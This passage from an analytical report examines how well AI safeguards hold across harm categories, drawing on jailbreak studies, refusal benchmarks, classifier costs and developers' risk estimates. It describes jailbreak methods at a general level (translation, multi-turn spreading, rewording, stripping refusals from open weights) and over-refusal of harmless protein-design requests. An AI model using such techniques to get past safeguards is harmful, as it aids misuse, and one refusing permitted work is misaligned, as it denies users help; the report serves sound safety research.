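Safety datasets have similar gaps across languages. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) audited 20 safety datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French. It found no native-language coverage of self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili, although African researchers had built dedicated hate-speech datasets for both languages. Press attention doesn't explain this well, since stories about chatbots and suicide are well known.

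Onuoha and colleagues also describe what developers seem to have fixed. Translating a single harmful request into Swahili used to get past safeguards easily. Recent commercial models mostly resist this, but spreading the request over a long conversation still works. Researchers had a convenient test for the translation trick, while testing long conversations requires native speakers to write and check them. This is only one example, but it fits the idea that developers fix what existing tests measure, and that the press affects their effort partly by influencing which tests researchers build.

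### Refusal training and classifiers

The make-up of training data would matter less if training on one harm also protected against others. Reflection trained Beam to refuse in a single process that covered every harm in its policy, and Beam then refused or redirected more than 80% of harmful requests in each of the 15 categories. That doesn't prove that protection carried over between harms, because the training data contained examples from every category. A proper test would leave one category out of training and check whether refusals in that category still improved.

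Reflection ran the same conversations on 12 rival open-weight models, which allows an indirect check of whether protection carries over. Models that refused more hateful requests also tended to refuse more requests about biological weapons. Across the 13 models, including Reflection's own, the correlation is about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. It falls to about 0.7 without the weakest model. Shared training could cause this pattern, but so could careful companies working harder on everything. Any carry-over is clearly incomplete, because Nemotron 3 Ultra refused 94% of hateful requests but only 67% of those about biological weapons.

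There is more direct evidence that bad behaviour spreads than that protection does. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which models trained to write insecure code went on to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Good behaviour might spread too, but the research doesn't establish that.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones. When Reflection rewarded the safety copy of Beam for refusing harmful requests, its success at refusing them rose by 8.3% in relative terms, while its rate of answering harmless requests fell by 10.5%. Merging it with the other copy undid about half of the gain and most of the loss. The harmless requests in this test came from sensitive areas close to the harm categories, and the finished model answered 81.5% of them. It answered 94.7% of a sample of 100,000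 ordinary prompts, about the same share as its rivals. Training a model to refuse questions about nerve agents therefore probably affects its answers about pesticides before it affects how it handles slurs.

Protection from classifiers carries over much less, because a classifier blocks only what its developers trained it to recognise. Anthropic's weapons classifiers don't block hateful replies, and they don't cover every danger in biology, since they let the toxin-design work through. Some classifiers are broader. Meta's Llama Guard 3 has 14 categories, ranging from indiscriminate weapons to defamation, but its developers would need to add another to cover a new kind of harm.

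Some of the safeguards developers build against weapons also reduce other harms. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened the safeguards on new models in 2025 because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon. The changes included tighter security and real-time monitoring. Tighter security also protects safeguards against other harms, such as abuse images, because someone who steals a model can remove them. Engineers who have built a fast classifier for one harm can reuse much of the system for another, although they still need new examples and rules.

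### Filtering what a model learns

Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the data before training. Bengio and colleagues write that filtering may work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop a weapon, than against simple ones, such as producing offensive text. They cite one study for each half of that comparison, so the finding is tentative.

A plausible reason for the difference is that making a weapon takes many specialised facts, and much of the relevant writing is technical enough to identify and remove. An insult takes only common words and some knowledge of what hurts people, both of which a model could learn from novels, history books and news reports about racism. A developer that filtered out everything that might teach a model to be offensive would have little training data left.

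Filtering training data matters most for open-weight models, because users can remove other safeguards. Researchers have tried to make trained models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but Bengio and colleagues report that further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse this. Knowledge that was never in the training data is harder to restore. But training sets are too large for anyone to be sure of catching every dangerous document, and filtering them can't stop a user from pasting one into the chat. Filtering also suits biology better than hacking, because attackers want the same coding skill that customers pay for.

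Reflection's choices don't follow this evidence closely. The company names adult content and personal data as targets of its safety filtering, and says that filters tailored to individual harms will come later. In its discussion of hacking, it also says it removed exploit collections and malware source code. If adult text behaves like offensive text, Reflection has filtered a category where filtering probably achieves less before setting up a dedicated filter for biological weapons, where it probably achieves more.

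Fear of headlines could explain this order, but so could practical differences between the filters. Adult websites are easy to recognise in bulk, and few people who use a coding model will miss them. Specialists have to define a filter for dangerous biology, and it may remove papers that legitimate researchers want the model to know.

### What an extra unit of effort buys

In 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies and government institutes, agreed on a list of safety research priorities. They described the science of preventing child abuse images and other image-based abuse as comparatively mature. They saw the main obstacles as getting companies to adopt common standards and existing tools, and making safeguards that users can't easily remove. On biological and chemical weapons, their priorities were still research problems, such as measuring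 uplift, deciding how much risk is unacceptable and finding ways to remove knowledge from a model permanently.

The effect of an extra month of work therefore depends on the harm. A developer working on abuse images can install existing filters and detection tools and be fairly confident that they will help. A developer working on biological weapons might use the month to run a trial in which most participants score zero, as they did in Reflection's. Such a trial prevents nothing by itself, but it could still be worth running because it might reveal a danger that justifies much stronger safeguards.

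The formula in the earlier worked example makes this comparison precise. If the remaining loss is L × exp(−k × e), where k measures how well effort works, then a small extra unit of effort averts about k times the remaining loss. The worked example used a k of 0.3 for both harms, but k should be higher for mature tools than for open research problems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that k is 0.6 for abuse images and 0.1 for biological weapons, and that the remaining loss from weapons is 150.

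| Developer | Remaining loss from abuse images | Averted by the next unit on abuse images | Averted by the next unit on weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has not adopted the existing tools | 100 | 60 | 15 |
| Has already adopted them | 10 | 6 | 15 |

Although weapons are the larger danger, the developer without the tools does four times as much good by working on safeguards against abuse images as on those against weapons. The developer that already has the tools should work on weapons safeguards. The complaint's fourth claim, about moving effort to uplift, therefore needs to be checked separately for each company.

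The science is more mature for some harms to children than for others, but the calculation treats it as equally mature for all of them. The same contributors listed mental health separately and asked for basic evidence on it, including real-world trials of how chatbots affect users, with developers releasing products gradually while the results come in. The psychological harms that Jiao and colleagues counted, which were almost as numerous as the sexual ones, mostly fall in this area, where the science is less developed.

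Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making child sexual abuse material with AI. Good detection tools on one company's servers don't affect those copies, so for open-weight models detection has to work before release.

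## How well safeguards hold in each category: attack tests

Developers can keep their budgets private, but outsiders can attack a finished chatbot and record how hard it is to break. If the complaint's third claim were right and effort followed the press, slurs and erotica should be harder to extract than help with weapons. At the best-defended companies, help with biological weapons is harder to extract than slurs and erotica. At several others, slurs, erotica and help with weapons are all easy to extract.

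### Hours for biology, minutes for other harms

The UK AI Security Institute measures a safeguard by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In one comparison, the experts sought answers about biological misuse from two leading models released six months apart. They broke the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known jailbreak. The second model took them over 7 hours, and they had to develop a new jailbreak. The Institute expects a novice would need far longer.

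In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's attack tests at the Institute, Davies compares categories on a single model. The team needed about 5 hours to break its safeguards on biological misuse and about 10 minutes to break them on other harms. Davies doesn't list the other harms, but they probably include offensive text, since he mentions that people often post a toxic reply online soon after a company announces a robust model. A developer that cared mainly about headlines would have built stronger safeguards against these other harms than against biological misuse.

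The Institute attributes the difference to targeted investment. Davies credits classifiers and extra training that companies aimed at a narrow set of requests. His team has helped OpenAI and Anthropic find and fix jailbreaks, so it knows some of these defences well, but the Institute hasn't published what any company spent. The Institute also considered whether smarter models are harder to fool. Across the models attacked in a public competition, scores on a test of graduate-level science explained only about 10% of the variation in how well the models resisted.

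Biology may also be easier to defend because, as the Institute notes, blocking a category with few benign uses hinders fewer legitimate users. A developer that put equal effort into preventing every harm might therefore still have its strongest safeguards around pathogens. This explains the gap between biology and erotica better than the gap between biology and hate speech, since few paying customers need a chatbot to write slurs. Hacking has many legitimate uses, and the Institute found much more limited progress outside biology, so cyberattacks may be the neglected half of the uplift class.

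Time is a rough measure, as Davies admits, because it depends on which jailbreaks the experts already know and because attackers improve along with defenders. The Institute doesn't name the models, and it sometimes tests versions whose safeguards differ from those in the public versions. It has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, and the answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. Protection can also be uneven within a single category of misuse, with models answering some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

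### What single prompts show

Most published tests are simpler. The testers send each model a fixed list of harmful prompts and report the attack success rate, the share of prompts that the model answers. Several of these tests make weapons look like the category with the weakest safeguards.

The clearest example is *Responsible AI Model Evaluations* (Naik, 2026), which tested seven models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models answered 35.4% of prompts about CBRN weapons and 22.0% of prompts about cyberattacks other than malware, compared with 4.5% for sexual content and 3.3% for hateful content. Naik calls the gap a systemic failure of current training methods. Based on these figures, the complaint would be correct about the results of developers' efforts, whatever their motives.

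Naik, an independent researcher, worked alone, and the study has weaknesses that matter for this comparison. It is subtitled as a nine-week study, but the nine runs took place within six weeks, between 10 April and 22 May 2026. Each run sent every model 400 harmful prompts from 22 categories, or about 18 per category if they were evenly divided. The nine runs together give a reasonable sample, but the prompts came from 37 older benchmarks whose builders wrote them in different ways for different harms.

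The grading is a bigger problem because its pattern search could add failures to some of the weapons and hacking categories but not to the main headline-prone ones. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, graded each answer, and a program searched it for fixed patterns. Any match counted as a critical failure, even if Claude Haiku rated the answer safe. Naik's patterns covered malware code, instructions for making explosives, leaked personal data and child abuse material, but not hate speech or ordinary erotica.

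The high CBRN figure probably isn't just a grading error, though. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) tested ten commercial models with its own set of 200 CBRN prompts. Each answer was classified by two people, who mostly agreed. The median success rate for plain requests was 33.8%, close to Naik's figure. The study included no hateful or sexual prompts for comparison. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security services and benefits from finding weaknesses.

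Their results also vary within the CBRN category. Across all attacks, models gave away chemical weapons information most often (71.3%), followed by biological (65.7%), radiological (58.2%) and nuclear (55.1%). A single CBRN figure could therefore hide the fact that a model's biological defences are stronger than its chemical ones.

In a third test, models failed most often on kinds of harm that tend to make headlines. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, sent 2,006 prompts to each of 15 models whose parameters are private. Failure rates were highest for hate speech (27.5%), profanity (26.5%) and specialised advice (23.2%). Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells AI security, and they deliberately included many difficult prompts. They warn that their category figures describe their own set of prompts and shouldn't be read as estimates of what happens in real use.

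Single-prompt tests give different results for which category is weakest. Naik's ranking is weaker evidence for the complaint because Cisco's test didn't produce the same one.

### Why the measures disagree

Wording can change a result more than the kind of harm does. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword harmful requests from the MLCommons benchmark while keeping their purpose. Across 31 models, the original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time and the reworded ones about 55%, a 14-fold increase. In Naik's results, CBRN prompts succeeded about 11 times as often as hateful ones. If the CBRN prompts were less blunt, that alone could produce much of the gap.

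Testers also disagree about what counts as harmful. A quarter of the prompts that Kumar and colleagues wrote asked for factual knowledge, and a developer may be willing to let its model provide some of it. There is less disagreement about slurs, because a reader can usually tell whether a reply contains one.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), from SecureBio, describes 542 prompts that 15 experts with doctorates wrote by hand. Models should refuse 249 of them for almost everyone, because they concern things like obtaining dangerous pathogens. Another 149 cover research that could be misused, and the experts would let verified scientists get answers to these. The remaining 144 are harmless questions, some close to risky subjects, that a model should always answer.

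Reflection's Beam did worse on a test that draws a stricter line on what to refuse. It refused or redirected more than 80% of the biological weapons requests in Reflection's own suite, but Reflection reports that it scored only 64.6% on the 398 BioTIER prompts that a model should refuse for general users. Many of the BioTIER prompts read like questions a working scientist might ask, so a model that has learned to look for bad intentions would probably let more of them through.

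Results also depend on whether a test includes classifiers. Conley and Chang tested models without the filters and system prompts that a finished product might have. Naik doesn't separate refusals by the model from blocks by a classifier. The Institute set out to attack the whole system, including any monitoring around the model. Leaving out a developer's weapons classifier will make that developer look much weaker on weapons, but may hardly change its result for slurs, which the classifier doesn't cover.

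Finally, the attackers differ in persistence. Naik sent each prompt once unchanged and once in a short scripted exchange, while the Institute's experts kept trying new approaches for hours. This difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose a test contains 100 CBRN prompts. Thirty-five ask for general facts, which the model always provides, and 65 ask for dangerous details, which it gives away once in 1,000 tries. Suppose also that hateful prompts succeed 3% of the time. The test will report a success rate of about 35% for CBRN, so the CBRN safeguards will look weaker, but a persistent attacker would typically need far more tries to get the dangerous details than to get hateful content.

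Now suppose an attacker rewords the same request 100 times. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^100

where p is the chance that a single try succeeds.

| Type of request | Success rate in a single-prompt test | Chance of success after 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN (dangerous details, for the 100 tries) | about 35% | 10% |
| Hateful | 3% | 95% |

On single prompts, the weapons safeguards look about 12 times worse than the hate safeguards, but they hold up far better against a persistent attacker. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker learns from each refusal. A developer may also notice someone who has sent 100 requests about nerve agents and close the account, which would increase the weapons safeguards' advantage against persistent attackers.

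A single-prompt test is a fair measure of embarrassment, because most people who get a hateful reply won't have spent hours trying to get one. The Institute's figures are a better guide to uplift, which takes sustained help, and they reflect well on the developers. Nobody has published both measures for the same model across the same categories, so it is unclear how far the two sets of results conflict.

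### How much developers differ

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, estimated the price of a universal jailbreak for four leading models (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Its staff ran the same attacks on each model and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The domains were chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and cyberattacks.

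Finding a universal jailbreak, one that works in every domain, cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one for cyberattacks alone cost $24 for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it estimates that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

FAR.AI's technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), counts 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 18 for Gemini. The price per jailbreak is roughly the total cost of using the model divided by the number of jailbreaks found, so these counts imply total costs of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. The $14,000 figure is a lower limit because there were no jailbreaks to divide by.

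The attacks were fairly unsophisticated. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI made roughly 1,500 attacks by combining publicly available jailbreaks with a few of its own, and chose not to run the hardest test it could. For some models, expert guidance increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. Since the Institute has broken every system it has tested, a determined team could probably break the two strongest models as well. FAR.AI acknowledges this and calls its leaderboard a floor.

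Other sources give the ranking some support. F5's *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) describes a general security ranking with Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last, though F5 is a security vendor and measures something broader than weapons. Davies reports a similar spread in biology, where his team needed about 30 minutes to break some developers' latest models and about 5 hours to break others.

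Developers rank in the same order in Cisco's tests of long conversations. Besides the single prompts, Conley and Chang ran 1,456 conversations in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. The table gives the attack success rate for six of the 15 models.

| Model | Single prompt | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 2.7% | 24.7% |
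| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on (xAI) | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off (xAI) | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Single-prompt results are a poor guide to how a model performs in conversation. Amazon's model had one of the higher failure rates on single prompts but the lowest of all in conversation, and Conley and Chang don't explain why. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, halved its failure rate. A customer who chose the faster setting, with reasoning off, would have got a much less safe product without any warning.

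These figures combine many harms. Conley and Chang give conversation results by category, but each category has only about five attacks per model, which is too few to compare developers on weapons.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* is the broadest comparison on biology alone, covering 52 models from 10 developers, released from 2022 to 2026. The most cautious model refused almost all of the dangerous prompts, and the least cautious refused under 10%. Many of the models that refused the fewest were old or small. Nearly all the models answered nearly all of the harmless questions, although the most cautious models sometimes refused harmless questions closely related to dangerous subjects.

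The prompts were direct questions, so the results show which models answer plain requests, not which ones resist jailbreaks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the dangerous prompts rose by almost 30% during the three months when SecureBio was finishing the study, after Google added a block that acts before or after the model. But in mid-July FAR.AI could still find a universal jailbreak for it at a cost of $278.

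SecureBio also mentions that an update to Google's mental health safeguards made headlines around then, while the biology change seems to have drawn no public comment. If Google were acting only for publicity, it would have had little reason to make the biology change quietly. Over the same three months, the refusal rates of GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 fell, so a developer's position can shift between tests.

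### Whether weak developers are at least strict about offence

The complaint suggests that a developer who guards carefully against slurs and erotica has little effort left for weapons. If that were common, some models should have strong safeguards against slurs and erotica but weak ones against weapons. The study by Galisai and colleagues is the best test of this because it applied the same kind of rewording to every category. Three language models graded each answer by majority vote, and people reviewed the unclear cases.

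The table gives the share of reworded requests that ten of the 31 models answered. The weapons column covers indiscriminate weapons, which for this benchmark means CBRN.

| Model | Weapons | Hate | Pornography | Child sexual exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 16% | 6% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 24% | 19% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 24% | 36% | 29% | 27% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 27% | 48% | 32% | 24% |
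| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 65% | 65% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 60% | 45% | 48% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61% | 68% | 69% | 50% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80% | 52% | 51% | 53% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80% | 74% | 57% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 91% | 64% | 60% | 70% |

Across all 31 models, the rates of answering weapons requests and hateful requests have a correlation of about 0.8, much the same as in Reflection's comparison of open-weight models. The nine models that answered fewer than 40% of the hateful requests each answered at most a third of the weapons requests, so no model was strict about hate and lax about weapons.

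Which category is better protected varies with how well a model's safeguards hold overall. Of the 11 models with the lowest overall failure rates, nine were stricter about weapons than about hate. Of the other 20, 17 were less strict about weapons than about hate. One likely reason is that basic refusal training catches hateful language fairly well, because the words themselves are a warning, while a reworded technical request can look harmless. Developers have to do extra work to block weapons requests, and the more careful ones seem to have done it. The two Claude models' zero failure rates on weapons are what one would expect from a company that runs classifiers only for CBRN weapons.

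The lower half of the table partly fits the complaint. Llama 4 Maverick answered four-fifths of the weapons requests and about half of the hateful ones. But a company that worked hard to avoid embarrassment wouldn't leave a model that answers half of all reworded hateful requests, so low overall effort explains this better than a trade-off does.

The figures are rough. The percentages imply about 45 reworded requests per category for each model, so a model that answered none could still have a true rate of about 6%. Graders were told to look mainly for practical help and technical details, and to mark an answer unsafe when in doubt. Those rules suit weapons better than insults, so the hate column probably leaves out some replies that would look terrible in a newspaper. The study also provides little evidence about hacking, because its "cyber offence" category consists of privacy and copyright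 violations.

Developers aren't consistent across their own models either. Grok 4.1 Fast answered 15% of the requests about child sexual exploitation and Grok 4.20 answered 77%, so an outsider's view of xAI's priorities would depend on which of the two they tested.

A separate test supports the low-effort explanation for Google. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to persuade a user to support things such as terrorism, torture or child sexual abuse. These outputs would make terrible headlines. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request without any jailbreak, compared with 35% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro and fewer than 10% for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. With Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning set to high, compliance fell to about 25%.

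Google has ample money and cares about its image, but its own safety report also noted that Gemini 3 Pro tried to manipulate people more often than earlier models did. The same research team found that harmful persuasion rose and fell unpredictably between Gemini versions over a year. That looks more like a gap in testing than a decision about which harm matters most.

Some of Grok's high hate figures may reflect a product choice by xAI rather than low effort, since the company has at times told Grok not to worry about causing offence. That wouldn't explain why a jailbreak for cyberattacks cost $24, because xAI has no obvious commercial reason to want one.

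Some categories are also easier to recognise. In XSafe AI's *A Safety Report* (2026), two image generators reliably suppressed nudity but often missed copyright violations and politically subversive content. Nudity is visible in the picture, while identifying the other two depends on law and context. A company could therefore block nudity more reliably because it is easier to detect, not because the company considers it more important.

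### Open-weight models

The results are worst for open-weight models. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro with requests about CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. A public jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model worked unchanged on the new one.

An attacker with a copy of the model doesn't need a jailbreak, because they can easily remove its refusals and switch off any monitoring. The Institute adds that the developer can't repair a weakness in copies it no longer controls. The Institute's experts broke the safeguards on open-weight models about as quickly as those on the least protected commercial models.

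In the study by Galisai and colleagues, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B answered 60% of the weapons requests, while GPT-5.4, which runs on OpenAI's servers, answered 24%. The gap was smaller for hate requests, at 45% and 36%. The models differ in other ways, but the results fit the idea that OpenAI's extra protection against weapons doesn't fully carry over to models it releases openly.

SecureBio found that even the best open-weight model in its study refused fewer than half of the dangerous biology prompts. Reflection has since reported a better score of 64.6% for Beam, the second highest among the 13 models it compared. Beam also answered 97.2% of the harmless questions, only slightly below the others. Open-weight developers can do better than most did before.

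A refusal score for an open-weight model mainly measures how often the model refuses when nobody has modified it. Refusal training makes it less likely that someone will get a slur from an unmodified copy and embarrass the developer by publishing it, but someone determined enough to get a pathogen can train the refusals away. The training therefore protects the developer's reputation better than it protects the public from people who want help building weapons, even if the developer designed it to prevent weapons misuse.

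This also limits what the best-defended companies can achieve. Marshall and colleagues warn of "safeguard arbitrage", in which a user refused by one model gets the answer from others. SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind the leading closed ones in ability, and concludes that strong safeguards on closed models offer little practical security while capable, permissive open-weight models are available. The Institute is more hopeful. It puts the gap at four to eight months and argues that governments can use the delay to prepare.

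Both could be right, depending on whether anyone uses those months. But at present, an attacker who fails with Claude doesn't have to wait for an open-weight model to catch up. They could try Grok 4.5, which FAR.AI broke at a cost of $58.

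## What developers' own documents show about priorities and costs

Attack tests measure how well a safeguard holds, but not why the developer built it. Developers state their priorities in policies, model reports and risk assessments. How much they spend on safeguards, and how many legitimate customers they turn away, shows how seriously they take those priorities. Much of the published detail comes from Anthropic, an unusually cautious company, so less is known about the rest of the industry.

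### Separate rules for severe harms

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published plan for handling the most severe risks from its strongest models. It names a few dangerous abilities and calls for stricter safeguards once tests suggest that a model may have one of them. A usage policy covers ordinary misuse and applies to every customer, including those who use the developer's weakest models.

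In an overview of its voluntary commitments, updated in July 2026, Anthropic places cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control over AI and manipulation under its framework. It assesses discrimination, child safety and elections separately. The strictest duties cover fewer risks. When Anthropic added special protections to Claude Opus 4, it described the measures for the public model as "narrowly focused" on certain tasks in developing CBRN weapons. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covers sabotage by AI systems, automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

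None of these lists includes slurs, erotica or political bias. On paper, Anthropic ranks harms much as critics say a developer should. Its framework includes hacking, but its risk reports do not treat it as a core threat. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the August edition, the blogger thezvi (2026) finds this omission odd. The blogger understands the argument that hacking alone isn't catastrophic enough, but thinks Anthropic has to deal with it in practice.

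Anthropic still does a lot of work on harms outside the framework. In the first half of 2026, it sent 15,079 reports to the US clearinghouse for child abuse material. Of these, 12,614 came from matching images against known material, and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for uncatalogued images. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which includes the biology and hacking cases described earlier, covers seven areas of misuse, including scams and influence operations.

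Written thresholds are also weaker than they look, because developers can change their own. Anthropic has narrowed its definition of the danger from novel biological weapons, so that it now depends on whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. thezvi expects any leading developer to rewrite a threshold that a seemingly harmless model has crossed, and to be cautious with a risky model that technically hasn't crossed one. If that is right, a developer's safeguards are better evidence of its priorities than its thresholds.

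Reflection's report on Beam, a type of document often called a system card, describes how the developer tested the model before release. The main test suite has 100 conversations for each ordinary harm, such as hate and adult content, and 100 for biological weapons. Testing for biological weapons also included a trial with 20 novices, knowledge tests and the BioTIER prompts on dangerous biology.

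More thorough testing for a harm doesn't necessarily lead to stronger safeguards against it. Reflection's Beam refused 62.9% of the BioTIER prompts connected with catastrophic harm and 67.3% of those about legitimate research that someone could misuse, so it was no stricter with the more dangerous group. Beam answered nearly all of the harmless questions, so its refusals reduced its usefulness very little, but it didn't refuse about a third of the dangerous prompts.

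### Anthropic's own estimate of expected harm

Anthropic's August Risk Report explicitly calculates the expected harm from well-resourced groups, such as state programmes, that try to build a biological weapon worse than any before. According to thezvi, Anthropic puts the chance of an attempt at 1% to 10% for each such group, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then releases the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade.

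Multiplying the three gives, for each group, a chance between

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 1 in 200,000

and

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 in 500.

For ten such groups, these figures give Anthropic's overall range, a chance of between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade of a disaster at least ten times as damaging as COVID-19. The top of the range is about 0.2% a year. The median forecaster gave the same figure after the laboratory trial, but that forecast also counted much smaller outbreaks.

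thezvi thinks these probabilities are too low. Anthropic itself says that the first step is probably already happening somewhere, which is hard to square with a 1% to 10% chance of an attempt. The blogger also considers 5% to 20% far too low for a release, given how often accidents have happened in the past.

The inputs to Anthropic's calculation are debatable, but they are the right kind, and press coverage is not among them. Hardly any public developer document gives a comparable calculation for slurs or erotica, so outsiders can't check whether Anthropic would rank them in the same way.

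### What the classifiers cost

A developer that runs a classifier on every request pays for extra computing each time. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei reportedly put the cost of Anthropic's biological classifiers at about 5% of inference costs, meaning the cost of the computing used to answer users. That would be a large sum to spend on one category of harm that very few customers ask about.

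Anthropic's risk estimates give a rough idea of whether such a price is worth paying. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Anthropic writes that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. Take the low figure of $100 billion for each percentage point. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer spends $10 billion a year on inference, so that 5% is $500 million. The classifiers would then break even for society if they cut the yearly risk by

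$500 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.005 percentage points.

That is one-fortieth of Anthropic's high estimate of 0.2% a year. Its low estimate, 1 in 20,000 per decade, is only 0.0005% a year. At that level, removing the whole risk would not justify the cost if the pandemic were no worse than COVID-19, and would just cover it if the pandemic did ten times the damage. The comparison is loose because Anthropic's estimate concerns state-level groups with novel weapons, while its classifiers mainly aim to stop novices. It also leaves out the harm from blocking research.

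The company that bears the cost gets almost none of that benefit. In the earlier worked example, a developer that considered only its own losses put less than a quarter of its effort into uplift. It is hard to explain why such a developer would accept a 5% charge on everything it sells, unless it expects regulators or courts to punish it for a disaster.

The 5% would be more informative alongside the cost of safeguards against hateful or sexual output, but no such figure is available. Staff numbers are also hard to divide by type of harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reportedly records that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, but better security protects against every kind of harm.

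### Legitimate work that gets blocked

Strict classifiers also stop models from helping customers with ordinary science. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) measured this in *RefusalBench* by giving 19 models 141 prompts about protein design, five times each. The prompts came in sets of three that asked for the same task and differed only in the target. One set asked for a protein that binds tightly to a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a bacterial toxin on the US government's list of controlled agents.

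A model that judges risk well should help with the human protein and become more cautious as the target becomes more dangerous. Weidener and colleagues therefore subtracted each model's refusal rate for harmless targets from its rate for the most dangerous ones. They also wrote 15 prompts that openly asked for help making something more harmful, which any responsible model should refuse. The table shows eight of the models.

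| Model | Refused, harmless target | Refused, dangerous target | Difference (points) | Refused, openly harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 4 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 23 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 30 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 67 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 42.1% | 38 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 13 | 96.0% |
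| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 79 | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0% | 1.3% | 1 | 1.3% |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards held up best in the attack tests, but they also blocked a large share of harmless work. Anthropic's safeguards also became stricter over time. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, and 21 of them concerned harmless human proteins. Opus 4.6 already refused every prompt about the most dangerous targets, so the test detected no improvement from the change.

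The stricter setting may also have made jailbreaks harder to find by blocking a wide area around dangerous subjects. Weidener and colleagues did not test this, because they sent only plain requests and did not try to jailbreak the models. A model can judge requests well without being robust to rewording. Grok 4.20 separated harmless from dangerous targets better than any other model, but it answered 80% of the reworded weapons requests from Galisai and colleagues.

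The "dangerous target" prompts also kept a legitimate research purpose. A protein that binds to a toxin could become an antidote, so refusing every such prompt may be over-refusal. The subtraction counts each of those refusals as a success, which favors the Claude models.

Anthropic's refusals seem to come from a fixed policy more than from case-by-case judgement, because the Claude models gave safety policy as the reason for 99.8% of them. Refusal rates depended strongly on the type of task. For harmless human proteins, the models refused about 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure and every request to make a protein more stable. For the middle group of targets, such as tuberculosis, they refused 35% of requests for data-analysis scripts and all other requests.

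GPT-5.5 refused all of the openly harmful requests, while GPT-5.4 Mini refused about one in nine. Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite refused 45%, compared with 96% for the larger Gemini model. Developers' frameworks tie strict safeguards to a model's abilities, so weaker protection on small models is expected. But users who are blocked on a stronger model can turn to a weaker one. The bird flu researcher in Anthropic's report moved to two weaker Claude models after classifiers blocked the stronger ones.

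Weidener and colleagues work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and say they have encountered inconsistent refusals in their own work. They have an interest in more permissive models, but they wrote rules for sorting the targets in advance instead of choosing prompts that models were known to refuse.

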